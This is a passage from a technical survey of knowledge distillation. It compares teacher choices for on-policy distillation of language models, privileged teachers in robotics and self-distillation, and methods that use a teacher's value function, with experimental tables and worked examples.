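| Mathematics, 1.5B | Future self | 57.0% | 47.4% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | R1-Distill-32B | 77.4% | 47.4% | 48.2% |

In code, the gap between the future self and the stronger teachers is far larger than the variation between training runs. Three runs with the future self ended with scores between 13.00 and 14.03, and two runs with each of the stronger teachers ended between 3.07 and 3.71. With the stronger teachers, the student's score had already fallen to about 4 by the second update.

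Under either teacher, the student's reasoning shrank from around 60,000 tokens per problem to about 1,500 within six updates. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, because in one variant the student of the 27B teacher kept reasoning for a median of 51,000 tokens and still scored only 4.53. An excessive learning rate can't fully explain them either, because reducing it to a sixth raised the Flash student's score to 4.48, still well below its starting score.

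Part of the future self's success came from the training settings. Ma scored the student's tokens at a teacher temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the teacher's distribution. Sharpening can help on its own: with a frozen copy of the original student as the teacher at this temperature, the student gained 1.77 points, about a quarter of its gain in the matching run with the future self. Two runs with the future self at 0.98, which adds almost no sharpening, reached 12.70 and 13.88. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the future self had learned.

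For mathematics, Ma correctly predicted before training which teacher would produce the better student. The future self's student finished 7.0 percentage points ahead (95% interval 4.9 to 9.2), and the two runs with each teacher gave similar results. However, the future self had an advantage besides its ancestry, because its reinforcement learning had used the same problems as the distillation.

Improving a model by distilling from its future self takes a lot of compute, because the future self has to be trained first. Training the coding teacher took about 747 million tokens, while distilling it into the student took 35 million. Distillation brought the student to 14.03 with fewer tokens than the roughly 42 million that reinforcement learning alone took to bring it to 10.17, but only because the teacher already existed. The student also finished about a point below its teacher on average,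 so anyone who could repeat the experiment would already have a better model of the same size.

A further-trained version of the student is more useful as a teacher when it is one of several. In multi-teacher distillation for language models, for example, each teacher is typically a version of the student that has been trained further as a specialist.

### Three ways to predict a good teacher

The simplest way for a developer to assess a teacher before paying for a training run is to measure how much the teacher's and student's likely next tokens overlap in the student's text. Zhao and colleagues used this measure in their study of semi-on-policy distillation, and Li and colleagues computed it from lists of 16 tokens.

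Ma instead measures how probable the student's text is under the teacher by averaging the token scores used in on-policy distillation, $\log\pi_T(x_t)-\log\pi_S(x_t)$. This average gap is zero if the two models agree completely and normally negative otherwise.

Suppose that at one position the two models give these probabilities:

| | "so" | "but" | "thus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
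| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With lists of two tokens, the overlap is 50%, because only "so" is on both. The average gap over the tokens the student might write is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx-0.30.$$

This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so the loss in on-policy distillation starts small when the teacher has a small gap.

On the coding student's reasoning, the gap was −0.021 for the future self, −0.121 for the 27B model and −0.123 for Flash. The future self therefore gave a typical token about 98% of the probability the student gave it, while the other two gave it about 88%. In mathematics, the gap was −0.022 for the future self and −0.067 for the 32B model. In both domains, the teacher closest to the student produced the better student.

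Closeness says nothing about whether the teacher prefers good answers to bad ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measure this directly. Let $\bar r$ be the average token score of a response. Their measure, informativeness, is

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}[\bar r\mid\text{correct response}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar r\mid\text{wrong response}].$$

If it is positive, distillation tends to favour the student's correct responses over its wrong ones. If it is negative, the teacher's signal favours the wrong responses on average.

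Informativeness was measured for four teachers, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. The strongest teacher, a reward-trained 4B model, averaged 65.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, and a reward-trained 1.7B model averaged 50.2. The 1.7B teacher produced the better student, which scored 28.1, compared with 26.7 for the 4B teacher's student. Informativeness stayed negative throughout training with the 4B teacher, but rose from negative to positive with the 1.7B teacher.

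Wang and colleagues describe the 4B model as a failed teacher and write that its student stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME problems throughout training. In their results table, however, that student scores 9.4% to 13.5% on the same benchmark, close to the 10.6% to 15.6% with the 1.7B teacher. Both students also had higher average scores than one trained on reward alone, which averaged 22.4. The table therefore supports the milder conclusion that the 4B teacher's extra strength did not benefit this student.

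### Where the predictors fail

Choosing a teacher by any one of these measures would have led to the wrong choice in at least one published case. In Li and colleagues' comparison, R1-Distill-7B began with a much smaller loss than JustRL, but it taught nothing. Ma cites another case, from Acikgoz and colleagues, in which a 32B teacher had the smallest initial reverse KL for two students, but a different teacher produced higher accuracy.

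Ma's own experiments contain a third exception. After the 9B model had trained on Flash's written solutions, the original model's future self was still the closest teacher, with a gap of −0.096, and Flash had the largest gap, −0.129. The student's average score changed by −1.28 points with the future-self teacher and by +0.48 with Flash, but neither change was clearly different from zero. With the future-self teacher, the best score in five attempts also fell by 8.8 points on average. The 27B teacher had almost the same gap as Flash, −0.126, but lowered the average score by 4.18 points. Closeness depends on the particular pair of models, and a teacher that suits one student may not suit another version of the same model.

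Informativeness doesn't explain Li and colleagues' results either. They paired correct responses with wrong ones and measured how often the correct one had the higher average token score. It did in 73% of pairs for JustRL and 75% for R1-Distill-7B, so the teacher that failed distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the eventual winner had negative informativeness at the start, so a developer who relied on an early measurement would have rejected it.

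Later in training, R1-Distill-7B's individual token scores became larger than JustRL's, but its total update stayed smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores may partly cancel out when the update adds them up, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Growing overlap between student and teacher does not guarantee that training succeeds. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed model pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, a separate paper with the same main title as Wang and colleagues'. During training, the students came to agree with their teachers at more of the positions where they had originally disagreed, but accuracy sometimes stalled or fell. One possible reason is that training also flattened some students' distributions, so the right token could remain the most probable one even as its probability fell.

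The signal looks weak even at the level of single tokens. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) generated many continuations after each candidate token to estimate how often the student would then succeed. They used these estimates to calculate which change in the token probabilities would raise the success rate fastest, and compared it with the change that distillation would make. Their similarity score is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

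For a 0.6-billion-parameter student answering true-or-false questions, the average was 0.044 on wrong responses and 0.011 on correct ones. Most of the teacher's guidance had little to do with success, and the useful guidance came mainly when the student was going wrong. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that applying the teacher's loss only to wrong answers did not reduce accuracy. How much the teacher and student disagreed barely predicted whether the teacher's guidance would help, with correlations below 0.05.

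A short trial run can at least rule out a harmful teacher. In Ma's coding experiment, two updates were enough to show that both strong teachers were harmful. A short trial is less useful for ranking the remaining teachers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two weakest teachers gave the fastest early gains on an easier benchmark but soon stopped helping on harder ones, and the best teacher's main gains came late.

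### Closeness and new knowledge

An exact copy of the student would be the closest possible teacher but would have nothing to teach, so closeness can help only if the teacher also has knowledge the student lacks. Li and colleagues treat new knowledge as a separate condition from closeness, and tested it by comparing teachers before and after reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B taught the 1.5B student very little, but Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, produced much larger gains and closed a larger share of the remaining gap. A reward-trained Qwen3-4B also taught a 1.7B student better than the ordinary version did.

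Nobody measured "new knowledge" before training. Li and colleagues infer it from a teacher's history, and the idea could become circular if any teacher that fails is then classed as having had nothing new. R1-Distill-7B could solve problems that the student couldn't, so it had knowledge the student lacked in the ordinary sense.

Li, Hou and colleagues found that a small share of a teacher's token choices accounted for much of its advantage over a 1.7B student. They let the student write its own solutions but replaced some of its tokens with the teacher's top-ranked token. The student solved 28.4% of problems alone and the teacher 76.9%. Replacing tokens at about 90% of the positions where the models disagreed, roughly 400 per response, raised the student's accuracy to 74.5%. About 25 replacements raised it to between 51% and 54% when made where the models disagreed most, compared with 36%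 when made at random positions.

By the end of training, the student agreed with the teacher at only 35.5% of the positions where they had originally disagreed. The rate was 14.6% where the teacher's first choice had not been among the student's 16 most likely tokens, and 37.0% elsewhere. The loss covered only those 16 tokens, so it did not directly raise the probability of any others. Yet the teacher's choices from outside the 16 were more useful on average in a separate test on ten problems that the student always failed. Replacing a single token with the teacher's choice raised the success rate by 5.3 points at these positions, compared with 1.4 points at disagreements in general.

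A descendant of the student can be better than the student and still close to it, because reinforcement learning can add a skill while leaving most of a model's behavior unchanged. A descendant usually also has the same size and architecture, which guarantees that the student can represent the teacher's policy. JustRL, DeepScaleR and Ma's coding teacher had all these advantages. Ma proposes separating the effects of these advantages by comparing a descendant with an independently trained teacher that is equally strong and equally close to the student, but has not yet run that test.

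Some successful teachers were trained from a larger model rather than from the student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained from a larger model in the same family as the 1.5B student, and the better teacher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in Li and colleagues' first comparison was trained from the 4B base model.

A student can also catch up with a teacher descended from it, leaving little more to learn from that teacher. When Wang and colleagues replaced the base student with the finished Qwen3-1.7B, the reward-trained 1.7B teacher became the student's direct descendant. With limits on extreme token scores, the student matched this teacher's average of 33.4% on four sets of competition problems. The reward-trained 4B teacher, which averaged 54.0%, took the same student to 34.4%. That lead is small, and the stronger teacher gave a worse result on one of the four sets. But this student could evidently learn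 from the 4B teacher, which had given the base model no extra benefit.

### Bringing the student closer to the teacher

When the teacher is distant, a warm-up can help, in which the student first trains on the teacher's written responses. Li and colleagues' base student did better after such a warm-up. It also began on-policy distillation with a much higher overlap and trained more smoothly. But the comparison student didn't get this extra material, so some of the improvement may come from more training.

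Ma's attempts at a warm-up were much less successful. After the 9B student trained on 1,110 of Flash's solutions, its gap with Flash was −0.129, no better than the −0.123 before. In three runs, distillation from Flash then raised the average score by 0.84 points, which was within the margin of error, and more than half of the responses reached the length limit.

A second warm-up started from the pretrained 9B base model and used solutions mostly from Flash and the 27B model. It moved the student further from Flash (from −0.161 to −0.272 on the student's reasoning), and distillation then cut the score from 6.69 to 3.61. Training on a teacher's text makes the student better at predicting that text, but the teacher may still assign low probabilities to the student's own writing. The two studies also differ in the amount of text and the difficulty of the task, so it's unclear how large a warm-up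 Ma's student would have needed.

Smaller changes can help when the teacher is already suitable. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions around each mathematics problem to match those in JustRL's reinforcement learning, the student closed about 85% of the gap, up from about 80%. Training the student on the same problems as its teacher also improved accuracy but made the student's output less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

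Wang and colleagues capped the size of each token score without changing either model. This raised the base student's average with the 4B teacher from 26.7 to 28.1, the same average it had reached with the weaker teacher and no cap.

### Preparing the teacher for its student

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a teacher could finish a response that the student had begun. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61.0% of problems when it started from scratch. It solved only 28.9% when it continued from halfway through a response by the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 22.4% from 90% of the way through.

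The baseline is the student's success rate when it starts from scratch, which was 12.5%. The student should succeed equally often when continuing its own half-finished responses, since the two halves together make an ordinary response. Measured against this baseline, the teacher's lead fell from 48.5 percentage points on a fresh problem to 9.9 near the end of a response. R1-Distill-7B's lead over the 1.5B student fell from 17.0 points to 6.9.

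Their remedy is to train the teacher for this situation before distillation begins:

1. The student writes responses, and each is cut off at a random point.
2. The teacher continues from there and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. Only the teacher's own tokens count in the update, so it learns to rescue the student's attempt without learning to imitate it.
3. The teacher is frozen, and ordinary on-policy distillation follows.

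*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, tested with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. For comparison, both groups also trained the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems. In the first six rows of the table, "continuing" means continuing from halfway through the student's response. In the last three, it means an average over four cut-off points. The two studies used different benchmarks.

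| Teacher | Extra training | Solving alone | Continuing | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole problems | Not reported | Not reported | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Student's attempts | 54.4% | 49.9% | 35.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | None | 46.6% | 37.1% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Whole problems | Not reported | Not reported | 32.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Student's attempts | 49.1% | 43.4% | 33.2% |
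| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Student's attempts | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% |

Qwen3-4B became worse at solving problems but better at teaching. The reverse happened with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose own score rose by 3.8 points after ordinary reinforcement learning while its student did slightly worse. But ordinary training did help R1-Distill-7B's student, and accounted for most of that pair's improvement. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether practice on another model's unfinished responses would work just as well.

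Ma, Liu and colleagues also had the prepared teacher write short stretches of the response, rather than only score the student's tokens. It took over when its most likely next token was a word such as "wait", which often marks a change of direction, and the student was unlikely to write such a word. These handovers raised the student's accuracy by 5.4 to 6.4 points whichever teacher was used, much more than preparing the teacher did. Combining the two brought accuracy to 47.7%. The same prepared teacher also helped a 0.6B student whose responses had not been used to prepare it, so one round of preparation may serve several students.

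Preparing the teacher made the least difference when the teacher was already descended from the student. With JustRL as the teacher and R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, preparation raised the student's accuracy from 42.0% to 42.8%. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher for the same student, preparation increased the gain from distillation from 0.6 points to 3.7, but JustRL gave a gain of 12.4 points without preparation.

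## What goes wrong when the teacher sees more than the student?

A *privileged teacher* sees information that the student will not have. Copying such a teacher can be the wrong goal, however good the teacher is.

Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and opening the wrong one gives -1. An agent can look behind the doors first, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so it opens the correct door without looking and gets a reward of 1. The student doesn't know, so its best policy is to look and then open the correct door, for a reward of 0.9. But the teacher never looks, so a student that copies it opens each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.

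The matching loss even favours the worse student. Here are two students that both open the correct door whenever they have looked:

| Student | Door A | Door B | Look | Cross-entropy with teacher | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Usually looks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.88 |

More data doesn't help, because it only brings the student's guesses closer to an even split, and every split between the doors earns 0. A better teacher doesn't help either, because this one already earns the highest possible reward. Querying the teacher on the student's own states, as DAgger does, teaches the student which door to open after looking, but the teacher still never advises looking at the start.

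The same problem arises whenever the teacher acts on hidden information. Let $s$ be the full state and $o$ the part that the student observes. Write $\bar\pi_T(a \mid o)$ for the teacher's action probabilities averaged over all the states that look the same to the student. The average forward KL then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid o))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi_T(\cdot\mid o))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_T(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid o))\right].$$

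The first part doesn't depend on the student, so training can remove only the second part, which is zero when the student plays the teacher's average policy. In the two-door example, the first part is 0.69. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that the average policy is the best that imitation can produce. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such teachers "inimitable".

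### Why robotics uses privileged teachers

A simulator contains the exact position of every object, while a real robot has only cameras and joint sensors. Learning from images by trial and error is slow because the robot has to learn to see and act at the same time, and the simulator has to render every image. A teacher that reads positions directly can learn the task without images. The student then only has to learn to match each image to the teacher's action.

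*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. The teacher saw the positions of the objects and tables and the forces on the robot's fingertips, and it learned by reinforcement learning on 16 GPUs. The student saw camera images and joint readings. It learned to match the teacher's actions on 64 GPUs, partly in states the teacher reached and partly in states it reached itself. On the real robot, without further training, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials and took 20.2 seconds per cycle. A human operator with over 1,000 hours of practice on this robot succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds, while one with about an hour of practice succeeded in 73% of trials.

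This works because the student can recover most of the missing information. If the camera shows the object, for example, the student can work out its position from the image. Serious problems arise when the student has to take an extra action to get the information, such as turning its head, and the teacher never takes that action.

### Deciding when to trust the teacher

Reward can tell the student that looking is worthwhile. In the two-door example, suppose that the student maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy with the teacher. If it looks with probability $x$ and otherwise guesses evenly, it maximises

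$$0.9x + \lambda \ln(1-x)$$

plus a constant. The best choice is $x = 1 - \lambda/0.9$, which earns $0.9 - \lambda$. With a weight of 0.1, the student looks 89% of the time and earns 0.8. With a weight of 0.9 or more, it never looks. Any fixed weight has a lasting cost, which is one more reason to fade the teacher out, as kickstarting does.

Fading alone may come too late if the student has already learned not to look for the information it lacks. Weihs and colleagues show this with a task called Poisoned Doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student must find by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. With four doors in total, a student that copies the teacher picks at random among the three without a code, for an average reward of −2/3. If it then trains on reward, it has to unlearn this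 habit and find the code by chance. In the experiments, pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone 0, and the usual combinations of the two −0.17.

Their method, ADVISOR, sets a separate weight for each state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can see, and measures how far this policy remains from the teacher. The weight on imitation is

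$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(s)},$$

where $D(s)$ is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy and $\alpha$ is a constant. Reward gets the remaining weight, $1-w(s)$. In the two-door example, the divergence is 0.69 before looking, so with $\alpha = 4$ imitation gets a weight of only 0.06. After looking, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher, so the weight rises to 1. The student learns from reward that it should look, and from the teacher what to do next.

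ADVISOR achieved the maximum score of 1 on Poisoned Doors. In a more realistic test, navigating simulated homes to a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning, 77% for imitation and 78% for a fixed mixture of the two. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR learned faster but finished at 30%, slightly below the 32% for reinforcement learning alone. The method needs a reward and a teacher that can label states during training.

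ADVISOR also assumes that the student should depart from the teacher in exactly the states where it can't predict the teacher. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample called Tiger Door. A corridor splits in two, with a goal on one side and a trap on the other, and the two swap places at random. A button elsewhere in the maze reveals which is which. The teacher walks straight to the goal, and the student can predict its every move until the corridor splits. ADVISOR therefore has the student imitate the teacher up to the split, and by then the student has missed the chance to press the button.

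TGRL uses a single weight for all states and adjusts it according to results. It trains a second policy on reward alone. When the main policy earns more than this second one, TGRL raises the weight on the teacher, and when it earns less, TGRL lowers it. Both policies learn from the same pool of experience. TGRL solved Tiger Door and three other tasks with the same settings. In a harder test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target angle using only touch and joint sensors, while the teacher knew the pen's position:

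| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47% |
| Imitation alone | 54% |
| TGRL | 73% |
| Teacher | 78% |

The student has to run its fingers along the pen to find its orientation, which the teacher never needs to do. TGRL decides when to reduce the teacher's weight by comparing against a policy trained only on reward, so it depends on that policy making some progress. It can also get stuck if the student would have to do worse than the teacher for a while before finding something better.

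Some robotics projects shift the student from imitation towards reward on a schedule. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid student that trains on a mixture of the two. The share given to reward rises gradually to 90% and stays there for the last 20,000 of 28,000 training iterations.

### Training a teacher that the student can follow

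Another remedy changes the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains both policies together and subtracts the KL divergence between them from the teacher's reward. In the two-door example, a teacher that opens the correct door at once earns 1 minus 0.69 times the penalty's weight. A teacher that looks first earns 0.9, with no penalty once the student has learned to do the same. If the weight is above about 0.15, the teacher earns more by looking first, which the student can copy.

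Comparing the teacher's and student's policies at every step would normally require an image each time. Messikommer and colleagues avoid this by training a third network to predict the student's action from the teacher's inputs, so the simulator renders images for only a fraction of the states.

In a test of the method, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to avoid pillars. The teacher received the pillars' positions and didn't need to point the camera at them, so students often flew into pillars outside the camera's view. With the penalty, the teacher learned to face the direction of flight.

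| Training method | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's records | 5% |
| DAgger | 8% |
| COSIL, which mixes reward and imitation | 30% |
| Shared output layers, no penalty on the teacher | 38% |
| Shared output layers and penalty | 46% |

Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, so the teacher's score did not reveal the problem. Most of the improvement over DAgger came from having the teacher and student share the layers that turn features into actions. The change to the teacher's behaviour added 8 points. The experiment used three training runs per method, and the standard deviation without the penalty was 11 points.

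*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can see instead of penalising what it does. Two networks turn the teacher's and student's observations into short lists of numbers. Training makes the lists agree when they describe the same moment and differ when they describe different moments, which encourages the networks to keep only information that both sides have. The policy takes only these lists as input, so the student can use it directly. Reward must not influence the networks, because when the researchers let it, teacher-only information leaked back in and the student's success rate on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

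The researchers compared RAIL with earlier methods on four tasks. In Corners, the agent has to find out which corner of a grid is the target, and only the teacher knows. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees every neighbouring square while the student sees only the three in front of it. The other two tasks have more complex observations. The table gives the student's return for QuarterCheetah and its success rate for the other three tasks.

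| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's records | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-informed teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the student the same information as the teacher, the earlier methods matched or came close to the teacher on every task, which is good evidence that the missing information caused those methods to fail. A student trained without a teacher also beat the four earlier methods on three of the four tasks, so learning from a privileged teacher can be worse than learning without one.

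Both of these remedies require training a new teacher in a simulator that can show the same moment from both points of view. A developer with a fixed teacher can instead train a network to estimate the teacher's missing inputs from images. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) reports that this method succeeded in 76% of 25 trials with a real robot arm. The method suits cases where the images contain the missing information. In the two-door example, the estimate would be a random guess, and the teacher's policy would still never look.

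### Distilling or learning directly

The alternative is to skip the teacher and train the student by reinforcement learning on its own observations. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on simulated walking and running tasks. The teacher received the exact state of the body, and the student received the last few images.

When the simulated bodies moved predictably, distillation with DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than direct reinforcement learning. But as the researchers added more random noise to every action, direct learning overtook distillation. Giving the student more past images sometimes helped direct learning but made training longer, and it didn't help distillation.

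Their theory suggests why. Suppose that each observation reveals the true state, except that with a small probability $\delta$ it may be misleading. If movement is predictable, a student that has seen the state clearly can work out what follows, so it is uncertain mostly in the first few steps. The return lost by distilling is then at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the episode, provided the student remembers enough observations. If movement is random, old observations may be little help in working out the current state, and the student can become confused at any step. In the worst case, the mismatch with the teacher's behaviour grows in proportion to $\delta$ times the length of the episode, and a longer memory doesn't reduce it. Direct learning avoids this problem because it searches for the best policy given what the student can see, and that policy may differ from the teacher's.

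The experiments also qualify Foster and colleagues' finding that copying from records need not get worse in longer episodes. In similar tasks, Song and colleagues found that it did get worse, and by more than DAgger did. Their students lacked the information needed to represent the teacher's policy, whereas Foster and colleagues' students could represent it.

Song and colleagues found that simply training the teacher with more movement noise than the student will face can improve distillation. When the student's environment had noise of 0.2, some teachers trained with higher noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The gain was large for a humanoid and modest for a dog. A teacher trained with noisy movements tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student can't tell them apart. The study did not cover tasks like the two doors, where the student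 has to act to get information.

The two approaches may also differ on a real robot in ways that don't appear in simulation. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, gave both approaches the same network design and the same amount of computation. To make direct learning practical, they used, without further training, a vision network that others had trained on natural images. The table gives success rates.

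| Task | Distilled, simulation | Direct, simulation | Distilled, real robot | Direct, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 94% | 99% | 30% | 77% |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 79% | 82% | 23% | 67% |

The distilled policies were also more fragile in simulation. When the researchers changed the objects' weight, the camera's view or the starting positions, the distilled policies lost about 42% of their success rate, compared with 14% for the directly trained ones. The real-robot figures come from 20 or 30 trials of one selected policy per method, so they are little help in estimating how much results vary between training runs. Distilled policies can transfer well, as the humanoid's did in *VIRAL*, although that project used far more GPUs and a different task.

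Direct learning in this comparison still used the simulator's full information during training, but only the critic saw it, and the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

### A language model that sees the answer

A language model can act as its own privileged teacher. In this form of on-policy distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also reads extra information, such as a correct solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt. Song and Zheng list OPSD, SDFT and SDPO as methods that use these sources. This kind of self-distillation is attractive because it doesn't need a larger model.

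Unlike in robotics, a student solving a mathematics problem could in principle work out what its teacher knows, because the problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. In practice, a student given a problem that is too hard for it is in much the same position as the agent facing two closed doors. A teacher that has seen the answer has no need to check a step or try a second method, and a student that copies it may stop doing these things.

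Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, work out when the extra information helps. They look for a teacher whose guidance changes the student in the same direction as training on reward would. One that meets this condition is

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) \propto \pi_S(a \mid s)\, e^{A_S(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $A_S$ is the advantage under the student's own policy and $\beta$ sets how far the teacher may move from the student. Suppose that the student is equally likely to check its work or to write down an answer at once, and that it then succeeds 60% or 40% of the time. The advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal teacher checks 88% of the time. A model that can see the answer might nearly always write it down at once. It would score higher than the ideal teacher on its own, but its guidance would make the student worse.

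Their method, JOLT, trains one model in both roles. As the teacher, the model sees the extra information and earns reward for correct answers, with a penalty for moving away from the student. This is close to what Messikommer and colleagues did with the quadrotor. As the student, it learns from the teacher's token probabilities. On MATH, a set of competition problems, JOLT matched GRPO's accuracy while generating one thirteenth as many tokens. A version that also rewards the student directly beat GRPO by 4.2 percentage points on MATH and by 9.9 on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks using apps. The theory explains these gains only loosely, because it describes a single update to a fixed student, while JOLT changes both roles at once and replaces the student's advantage with the teacher's own results.

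The best kind of extra information to give the teacher seems to depend on the model and the task. Armandpour and colleagues compared several kinds by how well the resulting guidance matched the most helpful change to the student. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a summary of a correct solution gave nearly twice as good a match as the full solution. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the summary was slightly worse, perhaps because a small model needs every step. A solution written by a 32-billion-parameter model helped the smaller student on simple questions but not on hard mathematics. Showing a wrong solution next to the correct one gave worse guidance on simple questions but the best guidance on hard mathematics. The researchers measured only individual updates and did not train students to see whether the same choices lead to higher final scores.

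## How can a student use its teacher's value function?

A teacher's critic estimates the return the teacher would earn from any state, but most of the methods so far don't use these estimates. Czarnecki and colleagues analyse three ways to use them. The student can imitate the teacher only in states where the teacher does better, use the teacher's values in place of its own, or receive extra reward based on the teacher's values.

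A small example shows how these differ. An agent stands at a fork with two doors. The main door gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The side door leads to a room with two boxes, one empty and one holding a reward of 10. The teacher takes the main door, and would open the empty box if it were in the room. The teacher's value is therefore 5 at the fork and 0 in the room, although the best policy earns 10 from either place.

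### Imitating only where the teacher is ahead

The first method puts a gate on the matching loss. With $V_T$ and $V_S$ for the teacher's and student's values, the loss in state $s$ is

$$\ell(s) = \begin{cases} H(\pi_T,\pi_S) & \text{if } V_T(s) > V_S(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the room, a student that opens a box at random has a value of 5, more than the teacher's 0, so the gate is closed and the student doesn't learn to open the empty box. At the fork, the untrained student also averages 5, which equals the teacher's value, so the gate is closed there too. Any further improvement has to come from reward.

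Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student that matches the teacher wherever the gate is open earns at least as much as the teacher. Suppose the teacher is still ahead somewhere. In the state where its lead is largest, the gate is open, so the student acts exactly as the teacher does. Both collect the same reward and reach the same next states with the same probabilities, so the lead in this state is the average of the leads in the next states. None of those can be larger, so they must all be equally large. The same argument applies to each later state until the end of the episode, where both values are zero. The largest lead would then have to be zero too, so the teacher can't be ahead anywhere.

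This guarantee applies to a finished student and doesn't show that training will produce one. The gate opens and closes as the student's values change, and a student too small to match the teacher may never meet the condition.

The gate also compares everything that follows a state rather than the effect of a single action. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which the teacher prefers a route that the student can rarely complete. A gate would be open at the start, but copying only the teacher's choice of route would cut the student's success rate from 66% to 24%. The advantage weighting that Sabbaghi and colleagues use avoids this loss.

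### Using the teacher's values for the next state

Actor-critic methods use the critic's estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return, which is called bootstrapping. The second method bootstraps from the teacher's critic instead of the student's, with the update

$$\nabla \log \pi_S(a \mid s)\,\big[\,r + V_T(s')\,\big].$$

On average, the bracketed term equals $Q_T(s,a)$, the expected return if the teacher took over after action $a$ in state $s$. In each state, the student therefore learns the action that would be best if the teacher made all later decisions.

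If the teacher's values are accurate and the student has separate parameters for each state, the resulting policy is at least as good as the teacher's. On the last step of an episode, the student picks an action at least as good as the teacher's. One step earlier, it picks an action that would be at least as good if the teacher took the last step, and the student's own last step is at least as good as the teacher's. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) gives this result for every state, not just the starting states.

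The student may still fall short of the best policy, because the teacher's values assume that the teacher will make the later decisions, but the student will make them. At the fork, the main door is worth 5 and the side door is worth 0, because the teacher would open the empty box in the side room. The student therefore always takes the main door, even though it would open the full box if it reached that room. A second round with this student as the teacher would solve the problem, because the room would then be worth 10. One round can miss an improvement that requires two changes to the teacher's behaviour.

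### Adding the teacher's values to the reward

The third method is reward shaping, which adds an extra reward at each step to speed up learning. The student trains on

$$\hat r_t = r_t + V_T(s_{t+1}) - V_T(s_t),$$

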